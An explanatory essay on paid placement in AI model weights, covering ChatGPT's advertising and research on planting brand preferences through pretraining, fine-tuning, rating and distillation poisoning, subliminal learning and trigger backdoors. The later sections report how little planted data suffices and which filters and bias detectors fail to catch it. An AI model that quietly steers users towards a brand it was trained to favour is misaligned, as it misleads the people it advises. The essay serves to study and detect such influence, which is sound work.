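# Paid placement in AI model weights, and how to detect commercial influence on training

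## What would it mean to pay for a place in a model's weights?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program that writes its answer one fragment at a time by predicting what text should come next. The predictions depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. Paid placement in weights is a payment, or some other benefit, given so that training will make a model favour a product, brand or view. An ordinary advertisement is text or an image inserted when the customer turns up, whereas a preference in the weights is already there. The model presents that preference as its own advice, so there is no separate advertisement to label.

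In letters to OpenAI and Anthropic on 22 January 2026, US senator Edward Markey raised the possibility that firms could pay a developer to train its chatbot more heavily on certain commercial content, and that users would have no way of knowing a deal had influenced the answers (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He asked each company whether it had entered into any such agreement or intended to. Six days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what the chatbot recommends.

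### One question, followed through a chatbot

When somebody asks a model "Which running shoe should I buy?", much of what decides the answer happened months earlier, in pretraining. In this first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection, much of it web pages. Few developers publish what they used. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text (a token is a word or a piece of one), followed by another 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material.

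Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet learned to behave like an assistant. It already leans toward some products. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) gave one base model the opening "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" and it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples. When the opening was "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10. Reviews and forum posts about running shoes presumably give a model leanings about shoes in the same way.

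Developers choose which web pages to train a model on and how often to repeat them. Ettinger and colleagues grade pages for quality and, in their illustrative example, discard the bottom 40% and repeat the top 5% seven times. They also shift the balance of topics towards science and software, because small trial models trained on that balance scored better. These are engineering decisions, and nobody has suggested a commercial motive for them. But a developer could use the same method to repeat pages because a shoe company had paid, which is close to what Markey described.

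The next stage, fine-tuning, trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or ratings to shape how it answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) distinguishes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, from reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and is rewarded for those that score better. Olmo 3's training includes a step between these two, direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers with one in each pair marked as better. Money could influence the examples, the ratings, or whoever supplies the ratings.

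How favourably a brand is rated in the training data can matter more than how often it appears there. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) describes a model that was fine-tuned to judge whether advertisements were relevant and favoured one retailer over most others. Retraining the model after removing a random half of that retailer's examples hardly changed the retailer's standing. Removing half of the examples that rated the retailer "good" or "fair" reduced the model's relative preference for it. This judging task was narrow and quite different from giving shopping advice, but a buyer of influence would care about the same mechanism.

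When a model's preference for a shoe comes from pretraining or fine-tuning, the person asking about shoes cannot tell from the recommendation whether that preference came from thousands of honest reviews or from a contract. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* makes this objection to the promise of clearly marked advertisements, arguing that without access to the training data or the fine-tuning, users cannot check whether somebody has tweaked the answers to favour a product.

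The remaining opportunities to pay for influence come after training, while the chatbot is answering. Before the model reads the question about shoes, it usually reads a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator, the company that runs the chatbot (often a different company from the one that trained the model). These instructions can be explicitly commercial. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, a shop called Acme tells the assistant not to bring up other stores and to steer customers towards Acme's own products. OpenAI treats following that instruction as correct behaviour, and few customers would expect a shop's own assistant to do otherwise. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that users may not know such instructions exist. The system prompt is a written record of the operator's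 instructions, but users usually never read it. According to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), most providers keep their system prompts confidential, although some publish them.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to never using system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, and says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Someone could check the first commitment by reading the system messages. The second is about the company's intentions in training, so users can only take its word for it.

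A chatbot may also use retrieval, which means fetching web pages or documents while answering, so that their text influences the answer without changing the weights. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the best running shoes under $100, when a new shoe company has paid to have its product discussed among the established brands. The model receives the sponsor's text along with everything else it has fetched and works it into the answer. Chatbots often list the pages they drew on, so the user may get a partial trace of the placement, but not the ranking that picked those pages over others. The arrangement is also easy to end, because the sponsor's text stops arriving when the sponsor stops paying, whereas a preference in the weights lasts until somebody retrains or replaces the model.

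A live web search can correct what the weights contain only if the model runs one. In a spot check, Parikh asked Claude Opus 5.5 to recommend brands in 42 product categories with web search available, and it did not search for any of them.

The last kind is the advertisement shown beside the answer. Wu and Bao call it static, in contrast to the "generative" kind, which sponsors pay to have written into the answer itself. Static advertising leaves the clearest trace, and it is the kind the large AI companies were openly selling as of May 2026. Both kinds can still end up in the weights, because developers collect users' reactions to answers and train on them. Wu and Bao warn that if some of those answers contained unmarked sponsored material, the next model may keep the bias without any record that somebody paid for it. A model could acquire a commercial preference this way even if nobody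 had sold a place in its weights.

### How much influence is there?

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, offer a definition that covers every one of these openings. Commercial influence, for them, is a shift in what the system tends to produce that serves an identifiable commercial interest, measured against what the system would have produced without the intervention. Let *x* be the promoted product, *u* the user's preferences, *c* the context (here, the question about shoes) and *π* the intervention. Then

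$$\text{influence} = P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\emptyset), u, c)$$

The first term is the probability that the system recommends *x* when somebody carries out the intervention, and the second, the baseline, is the probability when nobody does. The *do* notation means we are comparing acting and not acting, with everything else equal.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a shoe from an invented company, Fennick, in 12% of answers to our question before Fennick pays anybody, and in 19% afterwards. If nothing else has changed, the influence is 7 percentage points, or 70 extra recommendations for every thousand people who ask. If other things have changed, the 19% should be compared with how often the new model would have recommended the shoe without the payment. For example, the developer might also have refreshed its training data between the two measurements, after Fennick won a big marathon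 and got a lot of press. The new model might then have recommended the shoe 16% of the time without any payment, in which case the influence is 3 points and the other 4 are due to the marathon. Someone who has only the finished model can measure the 19% but can't work out how much of the increase is due to either cause.

The formula also applies to a particular user and context. An average of 7 points across all runners could mean a small push for every runner, or no push for most and a large one for beginners, who have no favourite brand yet.

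Qiu and Mei do not consider all such influence harmful, since a person overwhelmed by options may welcome a suggestion of a relevant product. They sort it into four tiers by what the intervention changes. The simplest is the product mention, where the system names the Fennick shoe more often. The next is framing. In their example, a company that dominates the treadmill market pays for a chatbot to tell somebody to invest in a good treadmill, without naming a brand.

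Framing can help a seller as much as a direct mention. Suppose the chatbot recommends Fennick in 30% of the answers that steer our runner towards cushioned shoes, and in no others. If 40% of answers favour cushioned shoes, Fennick's share is 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%. Raising the proportion of cushioned-shoe answers to about 63% lifts Fennick's share to 19%, the same 7-point gain as before. A test of how the model compares one cushioned shoe with another would show no change.

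The third tier is redirection of action. An assistant that books travel has to pick a service to search, such as Expedia or Booking.com, and the user never sees what the other one lists. The fourth is preference shaping, in which the system favours certain brands over many conversations until the user comes to want them and believes the preference is their own. Qiu and Mei expect detection to get harder with each tier, and they concede that evidence of deployed, commercially motivated preference shaping is still limited. Their case studies cover retrieval and agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), but the definition does not depend on where the intervention happens, and a change to the weights could in principle work at any of the four tiers.

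### Who paid whom?

The formula gives the size of an effect but not its cause. Fennick's 19% could have several causes that look identical in the answers but call for quite different responses.

In the simplest case, Fennick pays the developer, in cash or in another form, such as a discount on something the developer buys. Both parties know what they agreed to, and there is presumably a contract, or at least a change that someone at the developer deliberately made to the training data. Qiu and Mei consider disclosure the right remedy for paid advertising.

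Fennick could instead pay, or own, a company that supplies the developer with training data, and the developer might not know. This is possible because modern developers take in so much material from elsewhere. The text that Ettinger and colleagues used after pretraining includes reasoning written by Google's Gemini and by models from Nvidia and Alibaba. Developers also use outside ratings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the answers used to tune Tulu 3, another open model, and Parikh found that this step moved Tulu 3's picks about 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o itself recommends. The estimate is rough (the 90% interval runs from 2 to 14 points, and he had to test a later release of GPT-4o than the one that gave the ratings), and nobody had paid for anything. But it suggests that a supplier's brand preferences can pass into a customer's model without anyone at the customer choosing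 them.

A third possibility is that Fennick pays the developer nothing and instead fills the web with text. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of writing or spreading web content so that AI systems mention, cite or recommend its subject. Much of it targets retrieval, but when the aim is to get the text into training data and so change how the trained model behaves, it is a form of data poisoning. In this case, the developer is closer to a victim than a seller. Qiu and Mei classify steering by outsiders without the platform's cooperation as a platform security problem.

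The promoted product may also be the developer's own, in which case no payment is needed. Qiu and Mei call this self-preferencing and treat it as a matter for antitrust enforcement. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. This large gap does not establish a commercial motive, since training a model to know its own name might produce much the same result. Parikh also did not find that companies' models favoured their products in general. Google's models, for example, recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

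A model can also favour a brand without any paid placement, simply because people write about it a lot. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a model chose between one real skincare brand and nine invented ones with identical specifications, and it recommended the real one in all 670 valid trials. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) documents favouritism towards popular brands both with and without web search. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) links a brand's prominence in models' recommendations most closely to how often people search for it, then to online conversation about it, with advertising spending adding relatively little.

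If a chatbot recommends a brand over a more famous rival, that is not, on its own, evidence that the brand has paid anyone. Parikh found that models name Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. He traced the general pattern, in which models name the market leader but recommend something more specialised, through the training stages of three open models. He found the largest shift in the smaller Olmo 3 model when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Among 260,000 such pairs, he could find only three in which the better answer to a request for advice named the brand that models tend to pick, and one in which the worse answer did. He suspects that the models judging the answers passed on a general preference, since the pairs contained so few ratings of brands, but he says he does not know.

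## Has any AI company sold influence over its answers?

As of December 2026, nobody has documented an AI company selling placement in a model's weights. Several companies openly sell advertising space around their answers, and OpenAI staff have reportedly discussed giving sponsors preference inside the answers, but neither involves training a model to favour whoever pays.

Qiu and Mei's review of AI companies' official documentation in May 2026 is the closest thing to a survey. They knew of no working product with a disclosed open auction for inserting sponsored content into the text of an answer. This is fairly weak evidence about weights, because a private contract to change a model's training would need no auction, and neither party would have reason to describe it on a help page. The documentation is more useful as a guide to what the companies sell publicly.

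### What advertisers can buy

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). At first, only logged-in adults in the United States on the free tier or the $8-a-month Go plan saw them. More expensive plans have no advertisements, and people on the free tier can opt out in exchange for fewer daily messages. The advertisements appear below the answer, labelled as sponsored. By 21 October, the programme covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

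*Ads in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, describes the auction for the space as relevance-weighted and second-price. In the textbook version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score. Say Fennick, our invented shoe company, bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.5, for a score of 2.0. A rival bids $3 with a relevance of 0.6, for a score of 1.8. Fennick wins and pays $3.60, since 3.60 × 0.5 = 1.8, but only if somebody clicks. OpenAI promises that the answer above the ad would have been the same if Fennick had lost, which means zero influence in the earlier formula.

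The design of OpenAI's system gives some support to that promise. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a language model that reads the conversation and nominates advertisements, an auction tool that sets their placement and price, and another model that writes a neutral introduction to the advertisement. These run on separate services, models and code from the system that writes the answer, so an advertising outage does not delay the answer. This separation is a good reason to think that a sponsor's text does not leak into an answer while ChatGPT is writing it, but it is not evidence about training, because a developer that had sold placement in the weights could use the same design.

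OpenAI has kept adding ad formats. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* describes a test in which several advertisers share one sponsored unit. In October, OpenAI introduced visual ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, according to its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

The format closest to selling a model's words is the Sponsored Agent, which OpenAI announced on 16 September 2026 in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors, ask follow-up questions and then go to the advertiser's website. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, reports that the test involves selected advertisers in the United States, that the conversation carries a label, and that OpenAI keeps it separate from the user's original chat. The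 advertiser pays for what the chatbot writes, but the user has chosen to talk to the advertiser, as a customer does with the Acme shop assistant in OpenAI's own rules.

The table below sets ChatGPT as of October 2026 beside the positions of other companies, which Qiu and Mei recorded in May 2026.

| Product | What a business can pay for | What the company says about limits |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Advertisements below answers and during image generation; Sponsored Agents (test) | Labelled, separate from answers, no effect on them |
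| Google AI Overviews | Search, shopping and app advertisements above, below and in some markets within the AI summary | Existing auction and ranking systems choose the advertisements |
| Microsoft Copilot | Advertisements below the answer, with a line explaining their connection to the conversation | Separate from the answer |
| Meta AI | No disclosed paid placement in chats | Chats may be used to personalise advertisements across Meta's platforms |
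| Perplexity | No paid place among related products, though users can buy products through it | An algorithm ranks the product listings |
| Claude | Nothing | No sponsored links, no advertiser influence on responses, no unsolicited product placement |

These positions can change quickly. Perplexity, for example, was experimenting with advertisements in 2024.

The pledges also differ in how much they cover. Anthropic's rules out any influence by advertisers on what Claude writes, so a secret deal over the weights would break it. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that "ads do not influence the answers", which, read literally, doesn't cover a payment that never produces an advertisement. The same principle adds that OpenAI optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. In a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads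 on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a broader pledge that would cover paid placement in weights: "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you".

### What OpenAI reportedly considered

Three weeks before OpenAI announced those principles, The Information reported that the company's staff were discussing several ways to show advertising. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI may embed sponsored content directly into ChatGPT responses*, one option was for models to give sponsored content preference when writing their responses. A question about mascara might then bring up an advertisement for Sephora, the cosmetics chain. Internal mock-ups showed advertisements in a sidebar, and another proposal held back sponsored links until the user asked for more detail, for example by clicking on the Sagrada Familia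 while planning a trip to Barcelona.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI explores ways to make money from ChatGPT with conversational ads* (2025) describes how OpenAI might have made money from recommendations. OpenAI could take a cut of the resulting purchases, or companies could pay to have their brand prompted within the chatbot's decision-making so that it would recommend them ahead of others. A sauce maker might sponsor a recipe-writing chatbot to get its own ingredients into the recipes.

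The sources for this were anonymous, and the work was at an early stage. Advertising was officially on hold at the time. Altman had postponed it on 2 December 2025 so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. A spokesperson confirmed to The Information only that OpenAI was exploring how advertising could work without compromising users' trust. The product OpenAI launched in February kept sponsors out of the answers.

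The report is evidence that people at OpenAI considered selling preferential treatment in the chatbot's answers, but not that the company ever did so. The summaries also don't mention training. Paying to be "prompted" sounds like paying for an instruction added while the chatbot is answering, which the company could quickly remove.

OpenAI's published plans are vaguer. On 31 August 2026, the company said in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT. It may have meant Sponsored Agents, which followed about two weeks later.

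### Deals with publishers

An AI company can also trade prominence for something other than cash. In May 2024 the trade magazine Adweek reported on a leaked pitch for OpenAI's "preferred publisher" programme, which offered partner news organisations priority placement in chat conversations, among other benefits. If OpenAI gave a publisher better placement in return for a licence to its articles, that would be commercial influence over answers, although it would probably work through retrieval and the display of links rather than training. Contracts between AI companies and publishers are mostly confidential, so outsiders generally can't check whether any signed deal includes such a term.

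A licence could affect the weights even without a clause about prominence. If it lets the developer train on a publisher's archive, the model learns from everything in it, including years of product reviews. The publisher would then gain some influence over the model, even though neither side had negotiated for it.

Publishers have also started selling influence over AI answers. TIME makes machine-readable versions of its articles for the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, and brands can pay to include sponsored information in them, according to IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*. Perplexity has reportedly blocked the sponsored material and called the approach potential "cloaking", which means showing machines something different from what human readers see. A chatbot may also drop TIME's sponsored label when it condenses the page into a recommendation.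 The AI company receives nothing, so the arrangement is closer to the paid services for optimising web content than to a sale by the developer.

### Would it pay to sell the weights?

A preference in the weights has other advantages for a buyer besides being unlabelled and long-lasting. Ad blockers can't remove it, because they work by recognising and hiding separate advertisements on a page. The preference could also carry over into other companies' products that run on the same model.

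Influence over a model's weights would be awkward to bill for, however. ChatGPT's advertisers at first paid per thousand views, and they can now pay per click. Better measurement was among the most common requests during the trial, according to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), and by the end of August most campaigns used bids based on clicks or other outcomes. A change to the weights produces no separate event to count. Fennick cannot work out the baseline from the finished model, so it would have to trust the seller's estimate, and it could hardly take the deal to court.

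By a rough calculation, OpenAI would need about 600 deals like Fennick's to match its revenue from ChatGPT's advertisements, which had reached an annualised $1 billion by 31 August, or about $83 million a month. This assumes that ten million people a month ask ChatGPT about running shoes, that the deal raises Fennick's mention rate (the share of answers that name it) by 7 percentage points, and that one in twenty of the extra recommendations sends somebody to Fennick's website. The deal would then bring Fennick 35,000 visits a month, worth $140,000 at $4 each, the middle of the $3 to $5 range that OpenAI suggests for a starting bid.

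The traffic figures are invented, and a recommendation that people think is impartial may well be worth more than a click on an advertisement. But even if each deal were worth ten times as much, OpenAI would need 60 of them, and somebody at each of those companies would know the secret. One very large deal would be easier to hide, for example with a drug company or a supplier that offered a discount on computing. I expect that is the more plausible form of the problem.

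A trained preference is also slow to change. An advertiser can pause an ordinary campaign when the shoes sell out, or move its budget to another country. A model with a trained preference would keep recommending a shoe even after Fennick had recalled it. The developer could add an instruction telling the model not to mention the shoe, but that would leave the kind of written record a secret deal is meant to avoid.

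A company that sells influence over its model's answers also risks more than its advertising income. If the same model serves every tier, the paid preference reaches subscribers who pay to avoid advertisements and businesses that build products on the model, and both could leave if the sale leaked. Companies with large subscription businesses therefore have a strong reason not to sell. That reason is weaker for a company that earns little from subscriptions, or one that expects to run out of money before anybody finds out.

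OpenAI also currently has easier ways to raise advertising revenue. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that in November 2026 the company still had unsold space in ChatGPT and was trying to fill it through deals with two advertising technology firms. There is also plenty of room for ordinary advertisements, since about 20% of the questions people ask have direct commercial intent, according to an OpenAI executive in AdExchanger's *At its first ever Cannes*.

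But Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims for $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Even if advertisements had brought in $83 million every month since February, OpenAI would have needed nearly six times that amount in each of the last four months of the year to reach its 2026 goal.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders expect such pressures to lead AI companies to profit from manipulating users on behalf of advertisers and investors. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, published in January 2026, describes somebody planning a holiday who cannot tell whether an assistant recommended an airline because it was the best choice or because the AI company gets a kickback for every mention. It also notes that many ChatGPT users already believe they are seeing paid placements in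 its answers. These suspicions show distrust, but they are weak evidence of paid placement because models readily favour brands that have paid nothing.

OpenAI says that its advertising system runs separately from the model and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue, according to Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust*. The article also cites Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, who warned in The New York Times that commercial incentives could wear down the early safeguards, as she thinks happened at Facebook.

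Changes to OpenAI's rules about which advertisements may run give some evidence for Hitzig's view. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August 2026 OpenAI was accepting some health and finance advertisements and had changed its rules four times since March. Its promise about answers has not changed in that time. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, sees a large loophole in OpenAI's statement that it will add "formats, objectives and buying models". I think this overstates the case, because OpenAI goes on to promise in the same post that answers will always remain independent. Still, only OpenAI can currently check whether it is keeping that promise.

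The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants regulators to require independent audits and strict separation between the teams that optimise advertising and those that shape the model's behaviour. OpenAI's published assurances are mostly about separate software, which would not stop an employee from changing the training data at a sponsor's request.

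## Can training make a model favour a brand, and how much data does it take?

Training can make a model favour a brand, at least in the small models that researchers can afford to train themselves. Fine-tuning takes very little data. In one experiment, 25 altered examples among about 10,000 made a model advertise an invented company in most of its summaries of product reviews. In pretraining, experiments with real brands have altered between one token in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand. A buyer would probably want a modest, lasting preference in a model as large as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, and the published experiments have not produced one.

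### Repetition in pretraining

Pretraining repeatedly adjusts a model's weights slightly to make the token that came next in the training text more likely. If thousands of pages tell beginners to buy shoes from Fennick, each page makes "Fennick" a little more likely after similar words. The model can also become more likely to name Fennick when answering questions that none of the pages contain, because it uses the same weights for many similar phrasings.

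*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested this with real products. The researchers wrote 50 comparisons between competitors, such as HP and Epson printers, and picked a favourite in each at random. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had altered. The altered text was short dialogues in which an assistant always preferred the favourite, plus similar dialogues teaching 50 false facts. On questions held back from training, these models chose the favourite in more of the comparisons than models trained without the altered text. The difference was still measurable after fine-tuning on clean data.

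The altered text totalled 100 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues appear to have planted all 100 comparisons in the same model. If so, each comparison took up about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the training text. A million tokens is around 750,000 words, the length of seven or eight novels.

To sell a brand preference introduced in pretraining, a developer would need only the staff who assemble the training text and already decide which pages to repeat. The preference would reach every product built on the base model. It could also return in the next model, which starts from fresh weights but may well be trained on much of the same text.

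### A few examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, so each example affects the model more. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues altered a few of the example answers they used to fine-tune a 9-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family. The altered answers did what the request asked but also promoted a fictitious company called Gibble.

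They then used this model as a teacher for distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the output of another, usually to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. The 2-billion-parameter student was trained only on the teacher's answers to other requests, not on the altered examples. The table gives the share of answers that promoted Gibble. Models trained without the altered examples never promoted it.

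| Altered examples in the teacher's training | Requests tested | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (0.25%) | Summaries of product reviews | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| 25 (0.25%) | Other tasks | 0% | 0% |
| 50 (0.5%), spread over many tasks | Tasks used to train the student | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| 50 (0.5%), spread over many tasks | Tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |

The jump in the last row probably happened because the student's training data contained far more advertising than the teacher's. About 70% of the answers that the student learned from mentioned Gibble, compared with 0.5% of the teacher's training examples. The promotion also spread between different companies' models. When a Qwen model from Alibaba learned from a Gemma teacher, the rate for review summaries rose from 55.6% in the teacher to 74.6% in the student.

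The 0.25% figure makes the method look slightly more data-efficient than it was. Chaudhari and colleagues gave the teacher and the student separate tasks, so the 25 altered summaries were apparently the only examples of that task in the teacher's training set. The teacher might have promoted Gibble less often if unaltered summaries had outnumbered the altered ones.

Someone could get a brand into the training data without approval from anyone in charge at the developer. Developers buy example answers from vendors, who hire contractors to work remotely with little supervision. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that somebody could pay a few of those contractors to mention a brand. A contractor who did so could claim to have just been writing naturally.

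The defences they tested did badly:

- A perplexity filter, which discards text that a language model finds surprising, would have kept the altered answers. They averaged 7.8 on its scale, against 14.1 for ordinary training answers, and a higher score is more suspicious.
- Three standard bias detectors found nothing useful, which is unsurprising, since they look for insults and prejudice rather than advertising.
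- A 32-billion-parameter model, asked to rate each example for bias from 1 to 10, gave the altered ones about the same scores as clean ones.

The altered models also scored about as well as clean ones on general knowledge tests, so those tests would not have alerted a developer to the change.

Chaudhari and colleagues propose writing rules for each task, having a model flag the examples that break them, and reviewing the flagged examples by hand. A rule for review summaries might forbid suggesting other products, which would have caught Gibble. Such a rule is much harder to write for shopping advice, where a good answer should name a product.

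### Ratings that reward a brand

One common way of training on ratings uses a second program, called a reward model, that learns what kind of answer people prefer from pairs they have compared. It then scores the chatbot's new answers, and the chatbot trains on those that score best. If the ratings favour answers that mention Fennick, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and each round of training increases the effect.

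In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make an 11-billion-parameter model praise or criticise six subjects, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and Shell. They added planted pairs amounting to 1–5% of two public collections of ratings. In 10 of the 12 attempts to plant praise, the model praised the chosen subject in at least 95% of its test answers after three rounds. Criticism was harder to plant. Of all 24 attempts, 18 met their standard for success, and five ended with the intended praise or criticism in 3% of answers or fewer.

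Ratings can only reinforce answers a model already gives. Baumgärtner and colleagues planted both example answers and ratings, and concluded that ratings alone would probably work only if the model already named the subject in more than about 5% of its answers. By that estimate, bought ratings could help Fennick, which starts at 12%, but not a company that models never mention.

They also found a partial defence. When they used a reward model trained on clean ratings to score the altered model's answers, it picked few answers with planted mentions until most of the answers contained them. A developer can therefore protect itself against a dishonest supplier of example answers by getting its ratings from a separate, trusted source. This doesn't help if the developer itself is dishonest.

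The raters, the firm that employs them, or whoever publishes a collection of ratings would have to cooperate. A public collection could introduce the same preference into many developers' models. When another AI model does the rating, that model's owner could also influence the results.

Parikh found in three open models that training on ratings can shift a model's choice of brand even when the ratings hardly mention brands. Training on pairs of answers, one rated better than the other, moved the choice by 11 to 24 percentage points, whereas supervised fine-tuning had mostly left it unchanged. Training on the pairs also changed choices unrelated to brands. When asked to choose a sauce, the smaller Olmo 3 model picked pesto 5% of the time before any fine-tuning and 67% afterwards. Someone searching the ratings for a sponsor's name could therefore miss the data that changed the model's choice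 of brand.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking text

The student's training text included Gibble's name, so someone who knew what to look for could have found it. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a preference can also pass between models through text that never mentions it. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats an experiment in which researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answers "cat" more often than it did before fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues had earlier found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small open model.

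Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile in open models. It appeared when they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra numbers added to the model's fixed weights, but disappeared when they retrained all the weights. Even with an adapter, the effect depended on the adapter's size and usually required the same standing instructions in training and testing. One student model answered "wolf" about 50% of the time under the instructions it had trained with, and 20% or less under others. The researchers could not tell whether the same limits apply to OpenAI's models, because the company does not say how its fine-tuning service works.

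More realistic text can also carry a trait. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested social stereotypes instead of brands. They had teacher models write stories and code under instructions that stated a stereotype as fact, for instance that men make better leaders. They then filtered out every example that mentioned the group concerned, even indirectly. After fine-tuning student models from three families on the remaining examples, they asked the students questions whose only correct answer was "unknown".

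After training on the stories, the students' scores on a measure of stereotyped answering rose by an average of 16 to 25 points, depending on the model family. Code had a weaker effect, between 2.5 and 16 points. These figures use the highest scores reached during training, so they slightly overstate the effect. Mathematical solutions had almost no effect, perhaps because a correct solution leaves little room for variation.

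They also found that the effect was much weaker when the teacher and student came from different families, and in one family it vanished. It was much weaker, too, when the planted idea conflicted with what the model had already learned. In free-form answers, planting a common stereotype raised the share of biased responses by 26 to 62 percentage points, while planting its opposite shifted the answers by less than 5 points. If the same holds for brands, a market leader could strengthen its position this way more easily than Fennick could overturn it.

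Brand preferences can also pass through unrelated text. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) showed this by planting a preference for Fanta in a 3-billion-parameter model.

Only the teacher model's owner would have to cooperate, and the company training the student might never find out. Models such as Olmo 3 already learn from text generated by several other companies' models, so this is possible. A developer selling placement in its own model would have little reason to use such an unreliable method. The danger is greater for a customer who relies on reading a supplier's data before using it.

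Cho and colleagues found a statistical test that flagged 15 of 24 tainted datasets and none of 12 clean ones. It checks whether a model assigns a dataset a higher probability when given a statement of the suspected stereotype than when given neutral statements of the same form. But the tester has to guess the stereotype first, which for commercial influence would mean guessing the brand.

### Would 250 documents be enough?

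Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into their pretraining text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

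The researchers planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. The model produced gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally otherwise. Success also depended mainly on the number of planted examples in two other experiments. In one, a trigger made the model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

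A brand preference differs from a trigger phrase in how much other training data bears on it. A trigger phrase occurs almost nowhere else in the data, so clean text doesn't contradict what the model learns about it. Running shoes, however, are discussed all over the web, and most of that text recommends other brands. The more of it the model trains on, the more recommendations Fennick's 250 documents would compete with. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more data.

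The closest test with brands, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), doesn't settle the question. The researchers planted preferences for Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The planted text made up a fixed 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens. Before fine-tuning, the effect was roughly the same at every model size, particularly at the higher shares.

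But the largest model was trained on 20 times as much text as the smallest, so at any given share of planted text, it was also trained on 20 times as much planted text. The effect may have stayed steady because it depends on the share, or because even the smallest model had been trained on more than enough planted text. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to add the same number of brand documents to the training data of models of increasing size, as Souly and colleagues did with their trigger.

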